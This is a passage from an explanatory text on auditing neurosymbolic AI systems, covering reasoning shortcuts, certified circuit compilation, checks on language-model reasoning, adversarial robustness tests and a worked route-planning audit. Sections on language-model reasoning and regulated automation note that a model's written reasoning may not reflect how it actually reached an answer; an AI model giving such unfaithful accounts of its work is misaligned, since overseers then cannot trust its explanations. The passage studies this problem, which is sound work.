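A single DeepProbLog network cannot learn this table, because the system treats its readings of the two images as independent. For a 1 and a 2, each of the four ways to make 3 would have probability 0.25 × 0.25, and the total would be only 0.25. Training would penalise this low total and push the network towards one confident reading, though nothing in the data determines which one.

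A 2024 method called bears avoids the problem by training several networks. Each has to get the answers right, and an extra loss term rewards them for reading the facts differently. In the driving example, one network might report a red light for every pedestrian and another a pedestrian for every red light. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain predictions for both facts but confident ones for green lights, which all the networks read the same way. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single, more complex network that can represent readings that depend on one another, and matched or improved on bears.

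Neither method corrects a fact's meaning. The system still can't determine whether the image shows a pedestrian or a red light, but a person reading the proof learns that this leaf needs checking. The doubtful facts are also the best ones to label next. In the four-digit example, a single labelled 1 would resolve both uncertain rows of the table.

### When the system also learns its rules

In all these cases, people wrote the rules and only the facts were in question. Some systems learn both the rules and the facts, and Bortolotti and colleagues call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts. These shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

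Marconato and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A system could learn to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and to subtract the second reading from the first. This gives the right answer for all three kinds of training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

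Concept labels help less here, because a network can learn to recognise every digit correctly while the system still learns the wrong rule. A reader of its proofs would have to check the rules as well as the facts at the leaves.

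## What an auditor can check

An auditor who receives a prediction with its proof can test five separate claims. Each claim needs different evidence, although a tidy proof seems to support them all. A system can pass most of the tests and still be wrong. The table shows how each claim could fail in a route program that gets its facts from aerial photographs.

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
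| The rules are right | The rules count a footpath as a route for lorries |
| The compiled computation matches the rules | The compiler drops a proof, so the probability is too low |
| The answer follows from the facts | A step in the proof matches no rule |
| The facts are true of the input | The photograph shows no road from b to c |
| Changing a fact changes the answer as the proof implies | Removing the only road to c leaves the answer unchanged |

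### Checking the rules

Someone who knows the subject can read the rules of a logic program and object to them. No software can do this on its own, because a proof checker takes the rules as given. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a position paper from a research workshop, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can provably meet its formal specification and still not do what the user wanted if the specification misses part of the requirement.

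Even a reasonable rule can be wrong. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) uses Scallop to classify photographs of animals and vehicles from eleven yes-or-no concepts. In its table of concepts, a deer is a mammal with hooves and antlers, and a horse has the same entries except for the antlers. Most female deer have no antlers, so correct facts about a photograph of a doe would lead to the conclusion "horse". If the training labels name only the animal, training rewards the network for reporting antlers that aren't there. An auditor who checked only the facts would blame the network for an error caused by the rules.

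A rule can also be true but too weak to train on. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

### Certifying the compiled circuit

For most systems, the evidence that the computation matches the rules is a mathematical proof about the method, along with tests on small programs. Neither rules out a programming error that affects one particular circuit. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, a white paper from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics, describe a system that checks each circuit before using it. XLOG runs logic programs on Nvidia GPUs and, like DeepProbLog, can get facts from neural networks. It prepares a circuit in five steps:

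1. It searches for proofs and combines them into one formula, storing repeated parts once.
2. It rewrites the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of facts and negated facts, with extra variables that stand for parts of the formula.
3. A compiler turns the clauses into a circuit by splitting the problem on one fact at a time.
4. XLOG adds missing facts so that all alternatives of an "or" mention the same ones, then sorts the circuit into layers for the GPU.
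5. A logic solver checks the finished circuit against the formula.

In the last step, the solver searches for a combination of facts that makes the formula true and the circuit false, and then for one that does the opposite. If neither exists, the two are equivalent. Here is how the check would catch a faulty circuit for the route program:

```
formula    edge(a,c) ∨ (edge(a,b) ∧ edge(b,c))
circuit    edge(a,c) ∨ (¬edge(a,c) ∧ edge(a,b))

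counterexample: only edge(a,b) is present
                formula false, circuit true
```

The compiler has lost `edge(b,c)`. XLOG would return an error instead of a probability.

A bug could make the solver miss a counterexample, so when it finds none, it has to supply a resolution proof that none exists. Each step combines two clauses, one containing a fact and the other its negation. For example, "x or y" and "not x or z" yield "y or z". If the steps end in an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, there is no counterexample. Finding these steps can take a long search, but checking them is simple, and XLOG does so on the GPU. If the solver runs out of time or a step fails the check, XLOG rejects the circuit.

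The certificate shows only that the circuit matches the formula. Dubrovin and colleagues state that users have to trust the proof search and the translation into clauses. If the search missed the route through b, the formula would be just `edge(a,c)`, and a circuit for it would pass the check but return 0.5 instead of 0.86.

Equivalence alone does not guarantee the right probability either. Using the original route formula as the circuit would preserve equivalence, but it would add the probabilities of overlapping proofs and give 1.22. XLOG relies on its compiler's design to keep alternatives from overlapping, and the certificate does not test this. It also does not test the probabilities a network supplies, since the circuit does not depend on them.

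On a series of test programs, checking took about 99% of the preparation time, and compiling took at most 12 milliseconds. XLOG's answers to five small programs matched the exact solutions, but each query took about 0.8 seconds, 45 to 100 times as long as with ProbLog2. Reusing the circuit in training spreads the preparation time over the passes. On the addition of handwritten digits, the first pass through a small training set took 71.7 seconds and later passes took 0.25 seconds.

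A certificate of this kind would not make Scallop's probabilities exact, because Scallop discards proofs before it builds the circuit.

### Checking that the answer follows

The easiest claim to test in a logic system is that an answer follows from the system's rules and facts. Each step of a proof must match a rule with its variables filled in, and each leaf must be a listed fact. A short program can confirm both, and running Prolog on the facts alone provides a second check. If the system stored no proof, the auditor has to rebuild one, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

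Language models also write out reasoning that looks like a proof, and two studies from 2026 checked such text with logic software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles and rewarded it only for correct final answers. A program then extracted every plain statement, such as "Alice is a cat", from 1,768 correct answers to new puzzles, and a theorem prover tested whether each one followed from the puzzle's facts and rules.

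The answers contained 50.5 such statements on average, and 94.6% of them followed, which leaves between two and three unsupported statements in an average correct answer. In 89.4% of the answers, the conclusion followed from what the model had already stated. Wang and colleagues consider the remaining 10.6% an upper bound on unsupported conclusions, because their test also rejects some valid arguments that skip steps or work by elimination.

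Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a stated convention for the word "not". Conventions matter when rules form a loop, as in this program:

```
b :- not c.
c :- not d.
d :- not b.
```

No assignment of true and false fits these rules. If b is true, c must be false, which makes d true and therefore b false. Assuming b is false also leads to a contradiction. Under one convention, an atom counts as true if it is true in every consistent assignment. These rules have none, so every atom counts as true.

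Bao and colleagues checked at most two statements in each text, one about the truth of a key intermediate atom and one about the truth of the query. The table covers only correct final answers.

| Model | Correct answers | With a checkable statement | Contradicted by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 480 | 219 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 480 | 262 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 455 | 243 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 314 | 150 | 21 (14.0%) |
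| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 224 | 105 | 24 (22.9%) |
| Llama3-8B | 224 | 71 | 28 (39.4%) |

Llama3-8B correctly answered "yes" to 25 of 30 questions about loops like the one above, but the audit did not find the reason, that no consistent assignment exists, in any of those answers. A model that ignores the loop and follows the rules forward would also answer "yes". The audit detected no errors in the strongest models' texts, but about half of those texts contained nothing the software could check.

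A language model's written reasoning, even without errors, is weaker evidence of how an answer was reached than a logic system's proof. The logic system computes its answer from the steps in the proof, whereas a language model may write a valid argument for an answer it reached in another way. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) therefore counts written reasoning as neurosymbolic evidence only if it produces something that other software runs or checks, such as a query, a program or a formal proof.

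Bao and colleagues tried this approach with the three weaker models, which translated 44 puzzles into logic programs for a solver to answer. Accuracy rose from 49–62% to 74–95%. An auditor can then trust the solver's deduction but still has to check that the translated rules are right.

### Checking the facts against the input

Marra and colleagues describe explanations from systems with explicit rules as "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation", but add that these explanations don't show how the network produced its symbols. They suggest studying the network separately, for example by tracing its internal circuits. That could reveal why a network reported a road in a photograph, but an auditor still has to check the photograph to find out whether the road is there.

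Richards and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, carried out the broadest test of Scallop's reliability so far. They compared it with neural networks that read the input in the same way but had learned layers in place of the rules. The tasks were:

- adding two, three or five handwritten digits
- counting how many of two, three or five digits are a 3 or a 4
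- classifying photographs by the eleven concepts
- identifying plant species from the shape, margin and texture of a leaf
- solving Pathfinder, the puzzle about dots joined by dashed lines
- recognising 13 spoken words from their speech sounds

They measured how much accuracy a system lost when an attacker with full access to it made small changes to every input. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. The ranges in the table cover different values of k, the number of proofs Scallop keeps.

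| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: rules | Lost to attack: neural | Lost to attack: rules | Calibration error: neural | Calibration error: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% | 34.5% | 2.8–3.0% |
| Count 3s and 4s among five | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% | 2.1% | 1.4–1.7% |
| Photographs | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% | 12.7% | 16.1–17.7% |
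| Leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% | 6.6% | 6.3–7.5% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% | 3.6% | 2.6–3.8% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% | 4.7% | 5.3–8.7% |

Rules made the system much harder to attack on arithmetic and counting tasks. The counting task is the fairer comparison, because the neural network never learned to add five digits. On the leaf, Pathfinder and speech tasks, the systems with rules lost more accuracy than the neural networks. Correct rules don't protect the system once an attacker has changed the facts, because the rules then derive the answer from false facts.

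Ordinary damage such as blur and noise produced a similar pattern. When counting among five digits, the neural network lost 27.8% of its accuracy and Scallop lost about 14%. The two differed little on photographs and leaves.

Some large calibration errors don't show up in the average. Richards and colleagues also grouped predictions by confidence and recorded the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group. For counting among five digits, this was 32 percentage points for the neural network and 65 to 68 for Scallop. They attribute Scallop's poor results to the fact that its outputs need not add up to one. Accepting every answer above a certain confidence could therefore fail badly in some confidence range, even if the average looks good.

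The speech recordings included information about the speakers, so Richards and colleagues could compare groups with many training recordings and groups with few. The neural network's accuracy differed by 6.5 percentage points between them. With Scallop, the gap was 11.2 points for k = 3, 7.5 for k = 10, 6.6 for k = 15 and 2.6 for k = 20. Keeping more proofs seems to have narrowed the gap, but only at k = 20 was it clearly smaller than the neural network's, and the results have no error margins.

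Cutting k, the number of proofs the system keeps for each answer, to 1 after training changed almost none of these measurements. A developer could therefore remove most of the proofs behind each answer without visibly changing test scores, so an auditor would have to ask for the value of k.

Accuracy scores also failed to reveal a problem on Pathfinder. Richards and colleagues overlaid the network's predicted dots and dashes on the images and found that they did not match the real ones. The network predicted much the same pattern for every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. This reasoning shortcut was easy to see because the predicted facts were readable. The purely neural system had nearly the same accuracy, but it produced no dots or dashes to check.

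The attacks almost always succeeded against this shortcut, perhaps because changing one dot is enough to reverse the answer. Richards and colleagues see a close link between shortcuts and vulnerability, but their evidence comes from one task, and Scallop was also easier to attack on leaves and speech, where they reported no shortcut. On images of the same size, their Pathfinder system was about 73% accurate, compared with 87% for the one Scallop's developers had described, so better-trained versions may not have the same fault. Someone had to look at pictures to discover the shortcut, and the researchers call for numerical measures that could detect shortcuts systematically.

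### Changing a fact

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes that models should pass through several readable checkpoints on the way to an answer, and that people should be able to change the value at each one. Yang calls this generative interpretability. For example, when an AI agent handles a customer's refund request, the company can inspect and correct the amount the agent has calculated before the agent pays.

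An auditor tests such a checkpoint with a "do-intervention", which means setting one value by hand, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing the new answer with the prediction from the explanation. Yang argues that tools for interpreting a finished neural network usually fail this test because their labels only approximate what the network does. A single checkpoint isn't enough either, because the auditor can't tell from it which of several steps caused an error. The paper makes its argument without experiments, and Yang acknowledges that nobody has built a symbolic system that covers as much as a language model does.

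The route program passes the test. Setting `edge(b,c)` to zero lowers the probability of `path(a,c)` from 0.86 to 0.5. But an auditor who had seen only the proof through b would have predicted zero, so an auditor needs all the proofs to apply the test.

Passing does not show that a fact is true. The Pathfinder system would also pass, because flipping its one decisive dot changes the answer exactly as the rules imply. A harder test is to change the input. If someone erases a dash from the image, the matching fact should disappear and the others should stay. A change too small for a person to notice should leave all the facts as they were. Richards and colleagues used attacks to test how small changes affect the final answer, but they did not report erasing dashes.

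### Explanations in regulated work

In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) consider what an auditor would need in an industry such as drug manufacturing, where a company that finds a contaminated raw material has to follow a fixed procedure. They propose a design in which a formal model of the procedure determines the next step and a language model does the work within that step. For instance, the language model might classify the contamination as minor, major or critical. Other software then checks that the answer is one of these three words and that "critical" leads to a report to the regulator.

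They divide the explanation of such a decision into three questions:

| Question | Kind | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this step happen at this point? | Symbolic | The model of the procedure |
| What evidence did the agent consider, and how did it reach its judgment? | Neural | The language model's reasoning text and the documents it used |
| Did the result meet the formal constraints? | Combined | The record of the software's checks |

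The record of the procedure is reliable because the software follows that procedure, but the language model's account of its own judgment may not match how it reached that judgment. Rombach and colleagues therefore propose marking each part of an explanation as guaranteed or as a best effort. In the contamination case, the guaranteed parts would show that "minor" was a permitted answer given at the right time, but not that the contamination was minor. Some of the most useful checks, such as whether a corrective action deals with the root cause, require judgment that nobody can fully formalise.

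This is a research agenda, and its practicality remains untested. Rombach and colleagues cite a review by Colelough and Regli of 167 neurosymbolic publications from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 63% dealt with learning and inference, but only 28% dealt with explainability, which the field often advertises as a benefit.

### One wrong prediction, checked five ways

In this invented case, a relief agency uses the two route rules with a network that finds roads in aerial photographs. The system reports a probability of 0.87 that a lorry can drive from depot a to village c. The lorry sets out and has to turn back. The system has saved this record:

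```
path(a,c)              0.87
    0.95 :: edge(a,b)
    0.90 :: edge(b,c)
    0.10 :: edge(a,c)

best proof: edge(a,b), edge(b,c)
```

The auditor first shows the rules to a driver, who notices that they ignore weight limits. The agency should fix that, but no road in the area has a weight limit, so the omission didn't cause this error.

The auditor then checks the arithmetic. The route through b has probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The direct road adds 0.10 × 0.145 for the cases where that route is missing, for a total of about 0.87. With thousands of roads, the auditor would need a certificate like XLOG's and a separate check that the search had found every route.

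The deduction is also sound. Given only the two edges in the best proof, Prolog derives `path(a,c)`.

The auditor then looks at the photograph, which shows a road from a to b but a canal from b to c. To find out whether this is an isolated mistake, the auditor collects photographs of 50 other canals and finds that the network classifies 41 of them as roads. Its training labels recorded only whether earlier deliveries had arrived, and in the training region a road ran beside almost every canal. Confusing the two had never led to a wrong answer.

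Finally, the auditor sets `edge(b,c)` to zero, and the answer falls to 0.10, as the proofs imply. The system passes this test even though the fact was false. Painting over the canal in the photograph is more informative. The network's estimate for that edge drops from 0.90 to 0.08, which confirms that the network had misclassified the canal as a road.

The agency now knows it needs labelled canals in the training data and that rewriting the route rules would not have prevented the error. It can also search its saved proofs for other edges that follow canals and check those routes before sending another lorry.
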